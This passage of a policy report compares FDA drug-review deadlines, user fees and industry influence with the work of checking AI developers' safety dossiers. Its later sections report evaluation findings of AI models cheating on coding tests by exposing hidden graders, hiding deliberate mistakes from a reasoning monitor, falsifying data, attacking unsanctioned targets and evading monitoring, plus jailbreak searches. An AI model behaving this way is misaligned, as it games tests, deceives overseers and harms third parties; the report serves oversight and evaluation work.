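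The most reasonable estimate is probably that deadlines have a real effect on the safety of a small number of drugs a year, but a smaller effect than the first study suggested. FDA economists could not reproduce the link between deadlines and safety problems, but a result that isn't statistically significant in a sample with 11 withdrawals is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless. Defenders of the goals can also point to large benefits from earlier access. The estimated harm is too uncertain to justify scrapping goal dates, but it is enough to justify inexpensive precautions.

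### Making a deadline safer

The simplest precaution is an extension that reviewers can use when they find a problem late. The proposed PDUFA VIII letter includes a narrower, one-time extension of three months, which would follow a meeting about faults that inspectors found at a factory, according to Arnold & Porter. It would not help a medical reviewer who notices an unexplained death in the ninth month, unless the company submitted a major amendment.

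A broader rule could let the review team extend once for any unresolved safety question, if the team records the question and what evidence would answer it. The extension should not count as a missed date, or managers will discourage it. The body should publish how often it uses extensions, since companies would otherwise have good reason to suspect that they were hiding a staff shortage.

An agency can also move work out of the last weeks before a deadline. The Chamber says the new letter commits the FDA to giving companies feedback on the label one to two months before the goal date. That is useful if the FDA keeps to it, because staff reported rushing work on the label.

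Another way to save time is to advise companies better before they apply. The FDA's breakthrough designation gives companies with promising drugs more intensive advice. In a study published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* and discussed in ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), Amitabh Chandra and colleagues found that the designation shortened late-stage development by about 23%, with no sign that the drugs were less safe afterwards. The advice takes up reviewers' hours, but it doesn't reduce the time they have to review the finished application.

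A more ambitious approach is to make the decision in stages. With accelerated approval, the FDA lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market on early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 33 went on to full approval, 11 left the market and 8 were still waiting. The FDA took some safety action on 36 of the 52, usually by adding a warning, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years.

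Deciding in stages gave patients the drugs sooner, and the regulator acted on what it learned after the first approval, but patients were taking the drugs in the meantime. This approach works only if the first approval carries firm conditions and somebody has the time to enforce them. A regulator too short of staff to finish its reviews is likely to fall behind on the follow-up as well.

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies for seasonal rushes. The first is to cap a month's approvals at twice the average of the previous eleven months. The second is a "holding tank", in which drugs approved just before a holiday get a final check in January before they go on sale. The holding tank seems better. A cap could delay a good drug because of what else the agency approved that month, and it might move the rush into November. The final check delays a drug by a few weeks, and the same kind of check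 could be used for any decision made in the last days before a goal date.

Whatever else it does, a reviewing body should record enough to find out whether its own deadlines cause harm:

- the number of days between each decision and the goal date, including the original date if it moved
- the questions that reviewers still had open when they signed
- any extension, and any outside consultation that the team planned and then dropped
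- rejections as well as approvals, and what later happened to the rejected products
- every new warning, restriction or withdrawal for at least ten years

The PDUFA VIII proposals include an outside assessment of first-round reviews, covering approvals, rejections and extensions, that aims to reduce avoidable rejections and missed deadlines. With little extra work, the assessors could add each drug's later safety record to their data, which would provide part of what is needed to measure how deadlines affect drug safety.

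To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 15%, an agency needs about 140 drugs in each group. If it approves 50 new drugs a year and half of them are approved near the deadline, that takes more than five years of approvals, plus the years of follow-up. Detecting a difference between 5% and 10% takes about 430 drugs in each group, or 17 years of approvals. A smaller body, such as one that tests AI models in the few weeks before launch, might never collect enough cases. It would learn more by asking a second team to repeat some of the reviews that finished closest to the deadline and some that finished early, without telling the team when each review finished.

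## Checking whether industry funding has influenced the regulator

The drug companies that wanted faster reviews also pay for most of them, and every five years they negotiate the terms. Critics say that this has made the FDA too friendly to industry. Their argument has four steps:

1. The FDA depends on fees to review drugs.
2. That dependence gives companies bargaining power over the agency.
3. The companies' bargaining power changes the FDA's decisions about drugs.
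4. The changes last, and they serve companies at the public's expense.

Capture requires all four. Critics usually have good evidence that the FDA depends on the fees, but they conclude from that alone that it has been captured. Defenders correctly reply that a fee doesn't buy approval, but companies could still have influenced how the agency works and what it accepts as proof.

### How much bargaining power the fees give

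Fees pay for about three-quarters of drug review, so the FDA clearly depends on industry money. But the industry's bargaining power also depends on who would lose more if talks to renew the fee programme failed. The FDA would eventually have to lay off reviewers. The companies would lose their reviews, and a month's delay to a successful drug costs more than the fee, so an industry threat to let the programme die would be hard to believe.

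The companies can more realistically influence the details. They can oppose a new fee or ask for something in return. If the FDA goes to Congress without their support, it risks a fight over a law it depends on.

### Who negotiated PDUFA VIII

The FDA publishes minutes of its talks with industry, including who attended. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), ten agency officials met 17 industry representatives in the steering committee on 6 November 2025. Nine of the 17 worked for companies, including Pfizer, Eli Lilly, Amgen and Johnson & Johnson. The other eight worked for three trade associations: BIO, PhRMA (which represents large drugmakers) and the Consumer Healthcare Products Association (which represents makers of non-prescription medicines).

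One of the FDA's negotiators was Mary Thanh Hai, whom FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026) lists as director of the Office of New Drugs. Her office reviews these companies' applications.

The companies also helped to write the agreement. On 26 February 2026, 13 people each from the FDA and the industry went over draft passages of the commitment letter, and the FDA agreed to the industry's change to a passage on meetings. A month later, the FDA accepted the industry's revisions to the terms for outside assessments of the programme, which seem to include the planned assessment of first-round reviews. The companies and the FDA therefore both helped to set the questions for an evaluation of the FDA, so it may be less critical of both.

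The FDA consulted patient and consumer groups separately from industry. It held seven of these consultations in all, compared with 57 sessions with industry in the first nine weeks alone. According to the FDA, 41 people joined a two-hour call on 20 April 2026, from watchdogs such as Public Citizen and U.S. PIRG, universities, and many patient organisations. The groups reached the right officials, including Thanh Hai and other senior negotiators, but the FDA was presenting a nearly finished deal. According to its minutes for 13 November, the FDA had planned to pass the groups' earlier views on to industry in monthly reports.

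On that call, participants repeated that the deal had no measure of whether the fees were getting safer drugs to patients faster. They also objected that independent researchers couldn't attend the FDA's meetings with industry about drugs already on sale. The proposed agreement adds two more such meetings a year, on the Sentinel safety system.

The last consultation, on 20 May, took half an hour and confirmed that the talks had ended. The groups asked whether the FDA would publish its proposed changes to the law as well as the commitment letter. The FDA promised to consider it but said that doing so would depart from past practice. At the public meeting in September, FDA officials and trade associations presented the proposals for 100 minutes. Then 22 outside speakers shared 75 minutes, a little over three minutes each.

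Some of this imbalance is reasonable. Companies know what a dossier contains and which delays are avoidable, and few consumer groups could send 13 people to discuss the wording of a paragraph. Patient groups also don't always want a stricter regulator, and many take money from drug companies. Matthew McCoy and colleagues found in 2017 that at least 83% of the 104 large American patient organisations they examined did. But the commitment letter governs how a public agency spends its time, and the people who wanted it to measure health outcomes had no chance to edit the draft.

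### How a penalty became a discount

A proposal from the FDA itself was the clearest test of the industry's power in these talks. Companies often run their first human trials (phase 1) abroad, where they can start sooner and more cheaply. On 6 November the FDA proposed lower application fees for companies that ran these trials in the United States. Other companies would pay higher fees, plus an annual fee from the time they asked permission to test the drug in people.

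A week later the industry said that it shared the goal but that PDUFA was the wrong tool. About 90% of drugs fail before a company submits a marketing application, so yearly fees during development would fall mostly on products that never earn anything. According to the FDA, industry negotiators also asked in January 2026 whether the agency had considered a 2018 Senate report. In that report, senators complained that user-fee negotiators were agreeing on policy changes that needed new laws and presuming that Congress would pass them.

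By late February the FDA wanted to charge companies without US trials three times as much as companies with them. The industry called this "excessively punitive", according to the FDA, and proposed that companies with US trials pay half the normal fee instead. *PDUFA VIII Negotiators Reach ‘Impasse’ On America First Proposal* (Gingery, 2026) reported on 3 March that the two sides were stuck. Two days later the FDA agreed to the half fee and dropped the higher fee. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) describes the result as a $2 million discount in place of a $10 million penalty.

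The fee formula would cancel part of the companies' apparent gain. Application fees have to bring in a fixed sum, so each discount raises the full fee. Suppose 64 companies would pay the full fee of $4.6 million, and half of them qualify for the discount. The FDA would then collect the equivalent of 48 full fees, so the full fee would rise to $6.1 million and the discounted fee would be $3.1 million. If every company qualified, the full fee would double and nobody would save anything. The increase would come slowly, because the FDA averages the number of payers over ten years. In the long run, companies that test abroad would still pay for the discount, but their fee would be twice what the others pay instead of three times.

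Few companies may receive the discount before PDUFA VIII ends in 2032, because it applies only if a US phase 1 trial starts after 1 October 2027. Drugs take about eight years from the start of human testing to approval, according to a 2020 study in *JAMA* of drug regulation since 1983 by Jonathan Darrow, Jerry Avorn and Aaron Kesselheim. Companies might qualify sooner by running a small US phase 1 trial late in development, for example to see how the drug interacts with another medicine. In March the FDA limited the discount to drugs that begin clinical development in fiscal 2028 or later, but the August proposal, as Arnold & Porter summarises it, mentions only the date of the trial. The wording of the law will decide whether a late phase 1 trial is enough to qualify.

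The industry didn't get everything it wanted. In the PDUFA talks, the FDA refused to discuss the industry's request for quicker decisions on whether early trials may begin. The agency also kept a fee that the industry had criticised. Under the proposal, a company that paid no application fee for a drug because it treats a rare disease would pay half the full fee when it first applied to sell the drug for a common one. According to RAPS, the goals for reviewing applications are the same as under PDUFA VII, although companies would presumably have liked shorter ones.

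So the companies had enough power to defeat a fee they disliked, which supports the second step of the critics' argument. It supports the third step much less, because the dispute was about where companies run early trials. The FDA had told the industry that the proposal mattered to the administration, so the pressure for it came from politicians. It's hard to say the public lost when the companies pushed back.

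### Public comments and the bill

The FDA accepted written comments on the proposal until 16 October 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the FDA rejects too many applications that it later approves, and supported new meetings about factory problems. The International Pemphigus & Pemphigoid Foundation, which represents people with rare blistering diseases, asked for a more "patient-centered" approach to rare diseases, according to BioSpace. Christopher Freeman, who cares for a child with a rare genetic disease, asked the FDA to set up a permanent team of rare-disease specialists. Some executives doubt that the fee discount will work. Jeremy Levin, who runs Ovid Therapeutics, wrote in BioSpace that the discount arrives years after a company has chosen where to run its first trial.

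The American Action Forum suggested that Congress ask what the programme will measure and what the public will see. Asking would let lawmakers take up the consumer groups' complaint without reopening the whole deal.

The FDA must send Congress its final recommendations by 15 January 2027. The law renewing the fees would have to include the discount and the new rare-disease rules. Democrats will control the Senate in the new Congress, and Bill Cassidy, the Republican who chairs its health committee, is leaving that post, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The senators handling the bill may have different priorities from those in charge during the talks. Steven Grossman, the policy consultant, expects lawmakers to add dozens of unrelated FDA provisions because they see the renewal as a bill that has to pass.

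### Whether approval standards fell

Darrow and colleagues found that while fees were growing, the share of new drugs with at least two pivotal trials fell from 80.6% in 1995–1997 to 52.8% in 2015–2017. Pivotal trials are the main studies that a company uses to show that its drug works. The median number of patients in a drug's trials rose slightly over the same period, from 774 to 816.

A second trial can reveal that the first result was luck, so fewer second trials probably mean more approvals of drugs that don't work as well as they seemed to. Companies save money and time when they need only one trial, so the change fits what critics would expect.

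However, there are other explanations. In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to accept one good trial with supporting evidence. Companies also developed more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, where a second trial may be slow or hard to justify, and patients with those diseases often asked for earlier access. Drug companies also lobbied Congress, so industry influence may have lowered the standard without involving the fees. The study compares periods, so it can't separate these causes.

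Another test is whether the FDA leans towards approval when it disagrees with its outside advisers. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues (2023) studied advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021 and found that the agency approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported but refused 67% of those they opposed. On these figures, the FDA was far more likely to overrule its advisers in the company's favour than against it.

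Audrey Zhang and colleagues (2019) found the opposite pattern for 2008 to 2015. The FDA went against its committees' advice in 22% of cases, and in three-quarters of those it was stricter than the committee. The two teams probably classified votes differently, since their study periods overlap. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is good evidence of whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its committees.

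Approvals bunch just before the deadlines that companies negotiated, which is the best example of fees changing the FDA's behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how much harm this does.

### Staff who leave for industry

A reviewer might be lenient with a company in the hope of a job there. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) looked into this in the *BMJ* by tracing 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. (Prasad himself ran the FDA's biologics centre until the spring of 2026.)

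Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter (2023), in *Health Affairs*, studied political appointees across the health department between 2004 and 2020. They found that 15% came straight from industry and 32% left for industry. The appointees set policy, and most never reviewed a drug.

Both studies show that moving from the FDA to industry is common, but neither tested whether it affected decisions. Cancer specialists who leave the FDA have few employers outside industry that need their knowledge of drug trials. Moves by the most senior officials look worse, even if nobody did anything wrong. Patrizia Cavazzoni, for example, left as head of the FDA's drugs centre in January 2025 and became Pfizer's chief medical officer weeks later.

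The best evidence that future jobs can affect decisions comes from the US Patent Office, which is also funded by fees. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers at the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, generally pursued cases more aggressively if they later joined law firms that defended such cases. The lawyers may have been tougher because it impressed future employers. A drug reviewer's future employer may value either a reputation for rigour or a history of favourable decisions, so it isn't obvious which pattern would apply.

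The FDA could check whether reviewers favor their future employers. It knows who reviewed each application and what they recommended, so it could compare each reviewer's recommendations for companies that later hired them with the same person's recommendations for other companies. Fees don't cause the revolving door, because a company can also hire a reviewer whose salary came from taxes. Fees may even slow it if they allow the agency to pay better salaries.

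### Pressure from the people who control public money

Replacing fees with appropriations would move the bargaining to Congress. Since the end of 2015, Congress has attached a condition to the FDA's budget that bars it from accepting or considering any proposal to use genetically modified human embryos to start a pregnancy. Many people support this ban, but it shows that Congress can use the budget to prevent a review entirely.

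Political appointees can also intervene without changing the budget. In December 2011 the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the FDA, which was ready to let girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, charges no user fees but answers to the Commerce Secretary, who is also a political appointee.

The fees helped protect drug review from Congress in the 1990s by letting the agency hire staff without taxpayer money, but they did not protect it from the 2025 hiring freeze. In response, the PDUFA VIII proposal would set aside money that the FDA could use only to hire and keep drug review staff, aiming for fiscal 2025 staffing levels, according to RAPS. This would protect the money but wouldn't prevent another freeze.

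### Aducanumab

Critics of the FDA often cite its June 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. Biogen had run two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analysed data that had arrived too late for the interim analysis. In one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, or 0.39 points on an 18-point scale, but in the other the drug didn't help.

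FDA staff worked with Biogen on how to interpret the results, and they then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee. An investigation by two US House committees later counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them in one year, and criticised the FDA for keeping poor records of them.

The FDA's own statistical reviewer disagreed with the favourable reading, and so did the committee. In November 2020, ten of its 11 members voted that the successful trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain.

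The FDA approved the drug anyway, using accelerated approval, because aducanumab removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many scientists think help cause the disease. The FDA hadn't asked the committee whether plaque removal was good enough evidence. Three committee members resigned, including Kesselheim. Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Medicare restricted coverage to patients in trials, and Biogen gave up on the drug in January 2024.

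The case is strong evidence that an applicant can get too close to the people judging its drug. The fees may have helped make such closeness normal, because they pay for thousands of meetings a year with companies. But the fees didn't require a joint briefing document, and one approval makes almost no difference to the agency's income.

The European Medicines Agency also gets most of its money from fees, and its experts recommended against aducanumab in December 2021, so dependence on industry money can't by itself explain the FDA's approval. Other causes are at least as plausible. Patients had no drug that slowed the disease, the Alzheimer's Association campaigned for approval, and some senior FDA officials sincerely believed in the amyloid theory. Later trials gave that theory some support. Lecanemab, which also removes plaques, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, but the FDA didn't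 have those results when it approved aducanumab.

The approval of aducanumab would be evidence of regulatory capture if it were part of a pattern. In a January 2025 report, the health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab's. Three is too many to dismiss, but the report doesn't show that most accelerated approvals went wrong or that industry money caused the problems.

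### Telling capture from other causes

Each explanation for a bad decision predicts a different pattern across many decisions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Mistakes in both directions, including refusals of good drugs | Repeat reviews of approved and rejected products |
| Understaffing | More mistakes and delays when posts are empty, fewer when they fill | Hours per application and vacancies by team |
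| Political pressure | Changes that follow elections or appointments | Dates of interventions by appointees, and who signed |
| Capture | A lean towards companies that lasts through changes of government and remains in well-staffed teams | Reviewers whom managers overruled, later jobs, and other regulators' decisions |

The easiest place to start is probably the record of cases where managers overruled reviewers. If managers reverse recommendations to refuse a product much more often than recommendations to approve one, the agency leans toward approval, and that needs explaining. An auditor should also read the managers' reasons, because a manager may know more than the reviewer about similar products.

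Comparing regulators is useful because companies often send much the same evidence to several of them. A single disagreement, such as the one over aducanumab, proves little, but if one agency is more lenient for years, someone should find out why. Two agencies with similar funding could also be lenient in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it.

Congress introduced user fees in 1992 for new drugs, 2002 for medical devices and 2012 for generic drugs, and a researcher could use these different dates to test the fees' effect. If fees cause leniency, it should appear in each programme soon after its fees began. Comparing companies that pay with those that don't is less useful. Makers of rare-disease drugs usually pay no application fee and often win approval on smaller trials, but because the trials are small for lack of patients, they are weak evidence against the idea that fees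 cause leniency.

### Safeguards against industry influence

The fee formula already includes the safeguard with the clearest logic, an industry-wide revenue target. This target removes one motive for leniency, but companies still influence the terms of the programme.

Published minutes let outsiders see, almost week by week, how the fee proposal changed from a penalty to a discount. They are less useful for judging why the FDA gave way, because they summarise positions and leave out the arguments. A new body could publish each side's proposals and the draft legal text while there is still time to change them.

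**Separate negotiators.** The director of an office that decides on new drugs probably shouldn't bargain with the companies that submit them. Budget officials could negotiate instead, with reviewers advising them on what is feasible. The agency might then negotiate with less practical knowledge. The change would cost little, though no study has tested whether it would affect decisions.

Consumer groups need more than extra meetings, so the regulator could also give them the draft text when companies receive it, pay for independent technical advisers, and answer their proposals in writing. If the FDA had done this, it would have had to explain why the deal includes no measure of health outcomes. These steps would slow the talks, and the groups would need to disclose any industry funding.

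**Limits on later jobs** in the US still let former officials advise companies privately. The law permanently bars them from representing a company to the government on specific matters they worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. In 2024 Peter Doshi reported in the *BMJ* that the FDA's own ethics staff had told departing employees they could still give private advice. A longer ban might reduce the temptation, but it could also discourage specialists from joining an agency that already struggles to hire them. It would be better to first track where reviewers go and check their past recommendations, then restrict the moves that look harmful.

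Advisory committees and published reviews exposed the disagreement over aducanumab, though they didn't prevent its approval. Outsiders could read the statistician's objections, doctors could decide for themselves, and Medicare had good reasons to limit coverage. The regulator should therefore publish dissenting reviews with every decision and ask its advisers again if the grounds for approval change. In late 2022 Congress let the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before accelerated approval. That should shorten the time a weak drug stays on sale, though it is too early to know by how much.

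## Estimating the work of checking an AI developer's dossier

A drug reviewer can reanalyse a company's trial but can't repeat it, because that would take years and thousands of patients. Someone reviewing an AI model can repeat many of the developer's tests in days, given the model and enough computers. This is an advantage over the FDA, but the reviewing body has to pay for experiments as well as reading. The amount of work depends on what the developer hands over and how long the reviewers have with the model.

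### What the reviewer receives

The fullest dossier is the safety and security report under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For each of its most capable models, a developer that signs the code's safety chapter writes this report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, gives the developer's reasons for releasing it, and documents how the developer identified, analysed and reduced each serious risk. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

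The developer must add at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples show a reviewer what a test looks like, but a fault that affects one run in fifty would have only about a one in ten chance of appearing among them.

Developers submit the report without the model. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power to test a model through the developer's programming interface or source code. Christoph explains that it can use this power only if the documents are insufficient or its panel of independent scientists raises an alert. Without an alert, reviewers who want to rerun a test must first show that the documents left a question open.

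New York will receive much less under the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. The office keeps these summaries confidential. For models they release, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results of those assessments and the extent of outside testing. They may redact trade secrets but must keep the full text for five years.

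According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, neither of these similar laws requires any particular test. So the New York office will read the developer's summary of an assessment that the developer also designed. It can check the summary against what the developer has published, but the summary gives it no data to reanalyse.

The US federal government takes nearly the opposite approach, starting with the model. Under a 2026 executive order, security agencies are building a classified test of cyber abilities. If a participating developer's model reaches the test's threshold, the agencies ask for up to 30 days of access before the model is first released to selected partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

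The most useful documents may be ones that no outsider routinely receives. The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the company's most capable model, summarises an internal report. OpenAI's leaders used that report to decide that the model was safe to release.

### Six checks

A reviewer who has both the dossier and the model can work through six checks. Here, elicitation means testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, so that they don't mistake a low score for a lack of ability. A transcript is the complete record of a test run, including the model's written reasoning if the developer shares it. The hours in the table are assumptions, and every row except the last covers one risk area, such as biological weapons.

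| Check | Skill | Computing power | Access | Hours, low | Hours, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the tests fit the claimed risk? | A specialist in the risk, such as a virologist | Almost none | Test questions, scoring rules and the developer's account of the threat | 40 | 120 |
| Was elicitation strong enough? | Engineers who build AI agents | High | A version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests | 80 | 400 |
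| Do the results hold up in a rerun? | Software engineers and a statistician | Moderate to high | The release version and the developer's test set-up | 80 | 320 |
| What do the transcripts show? | Engineers and risk specialists | Low, or moderate if AI tools help | Full transcripts with the model's reasoning | 40 | 320 |
| Do the safeguards work? | People experienced in breaking them | High | The release version with its safeguards, and feedback on what they block | 80 | 400 |
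| Does the conclusion follow? (once per release) | Senior reviewers | None | All of the above, and the developer's internal reports | 80 | 400 |

The low estimates are mostly for one or two people working for a week, and the high ones are for teams of up to five working for two weeks.

### Whether the tests fit the risk

A developer can't safely test whether its model would help someone start an epidemic, so it tests something related. To judge whether Astra could help an expert design a new pathogen, OpenAI asked it, among other things, to predict how small changes to a human protein would affect the protein's function. Astra scored below the threshold of concern. A biologist has to decide how much that score reveals about designing pathogens, and whether the threshold is in the right place. OpenAI says that the threshold was difficult to set, and that it relied on internal discussion and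 a survey of 14 outside experts.

Specialists can find some faults in tests without running anything. OpenAI is retiring a test in which a model designs DNA sequences, because the test scored the designs against another AI model's predictions instead of laboratory results. The model being tested could have scored well by copying the other model's mistakes.

Other faults make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated, because on one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw from memory.

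### Whether elicitation was strong enough

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and the threshold is 80%, the score of a panel of experts. Astra scored 63%, but it refused to answer many of the questions, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one, which is the cautious choice. The true figure is between them, and a reviewer could narrow the range by giving the same questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

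A test can also stop too early. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without help from its security experts. The model took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so a reviewer who allowed one day would have recorded a failure. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

AISI found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use changes its measured ability and how fast the best models appear to improve, according to a summary on its blog. Two honest testers who set different limits can therefore reach different conclusions about the same model. A reviewer should ask what limit the developer set and whether scores were still rising when the tests reached it.

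### Rerunning the tests and reading the transcripts

METR's (2026) study of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows why a single score is not enough. METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, tested the model shortly before its release in July 2026. It gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results, METR estimates a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

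GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. In one case it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to mark its work, and in another it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
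|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11 hours. The lowest implies that the model can do a long day's work, and the highest implies that it can do nearly seven weeks' work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. A developer could have put any one of them in its summary without saying anything false, and a reader of the summary wouldn't have known about the other two.

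Each treatment is defensible. A model that breaks the rules hasn't done the task, so scoring the run as a failure seems right. But finding a hidden flaw in a test takes skill, and the model might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't been able to cheat. Leaving those runs out avoids the question, but it also removed all the data for several of the long tasks that give METR the most information about a capable model.

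Multiple testers have found cheating in multiple models. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A body that reruns tests should therefore expect to spend time deciding what counts as a success, and should write down the rules before it sees the results.

Transcripts can reveal faults in the test as well as in the model, including some that the scores alone would not show. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, the model had to pick the working proteins from a group of five without knowing how many worked. By reading transcripts, OpenAI discovered that some interim versions of the model had inferred the number from the name of a setting in the test environment.

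At half an hour per transcript, reviewers can read 80 transcripts in 40 hours and 640 in 320 hours, but a single evaluation can produce thousands. AISI has built software to help its staff choose what to read closely and check their interpretations against the record.

AI tools can help to search the rest, but they may miss a model that is hiding something. OpenAI instructed Astra to get questions wrong on purpose and to conceal it. A second model that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment shows that it can hide mistakes but not whether it tends to. Even so, a clean transcript is weaker evidence than it was a few months earlier.

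Rerunning dangerous tests also requires a secure test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine cyber evaluation in which AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. AISI had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do. It has since changed the security of its test environment. A new reviewing body would need its own security engineers before running its first cyber test.

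### Testing the safeguards

If a model has dangerous abilities, the argument for releasing it rests on safeguards such as training the model to refuse, filters that block harmful answers, and bans on suspicious accounts. Testers look for jailbreaks, prompts that get around these safeguards.

This check can use a great deal of computing power. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 1,000 specialised AI chips running for more than eight days. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models attacking it. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, those hours would cost $400,000. A reviewer doesn't need as much computing power, because it can concentrate on variations of the attacks that came closest to working.

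Access matters as much as computing power. OpenAI's own testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules that its filters apply. Four private companies also searched for jailbreaks, and OpenAI showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This is stronger evidence than the same result from ordinary accounts, which don't show which stage blocked an attempt, but it would be stronger still if someone other than OpenAI had set the criteria.

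A specialist has to interpret failure rates. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A biologist has to read Astra's answers to the other 17% of harmful requests to judge whether they matter, because some may have been vague and others useful to an attacker.

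### Whether the conclusion follows

The last check is whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion. AISI's pre-release tests of Astra illustrate how difficult this can be. In the system card's opening summary, OpenAI says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol (more likely to do what people intend) and better at staying within its authorised scope.

AISI tested Astra in simulations where it could attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The summary omits this finding.

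Both claims could be true because they come from different tests. In a separate evaluation, AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. The simulated attacks were also hard to interpret. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence about its real-world behaviour. But models from other companies had wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their instructions. AISI was still running experiments to settle this when OpenAI published the card.

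A senior reviewer has to judge which test is closer to the way people will use the model, because scores can't show this. An FDA office director makes a similar judgement when the statistician and the medical reviewer disagree. The reviewer needs AISI's results and OpenAI's side by side, which the summary doesn't provide.

METR also had to make a judgement about GPT-5.6 Sol, since its own measurement had failed. It used the long-term trend in AI abilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it isn't fully independent of the developer.

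### How long the outside testers had

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days. For two of those days, it had high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

When Astra worked at its highest effort, its reasoning showed that it suspected a test in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned, though on their own they would look like a large improvement.

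AISI also had limited time. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring. For example, Astra could solve much harder mathematics problems without writing down reasoning for a monitor to read. AISI did not finish the tests in which the model acts as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would get past monitors in practice. It also reported that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in some long cyber simulations.

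METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol lists the access METR had, including the model's full reasoning and a version without the usual refusals, but not how many days it lasted. More time would not have answered every question. METR worries that future models might appear well behaved only because they have learned to avoid detection. According to METR, testing before release cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

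METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and METR warns the public not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

These cases seem to be typical. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access and information and little time. The EU's code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

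### A low and a high estimate

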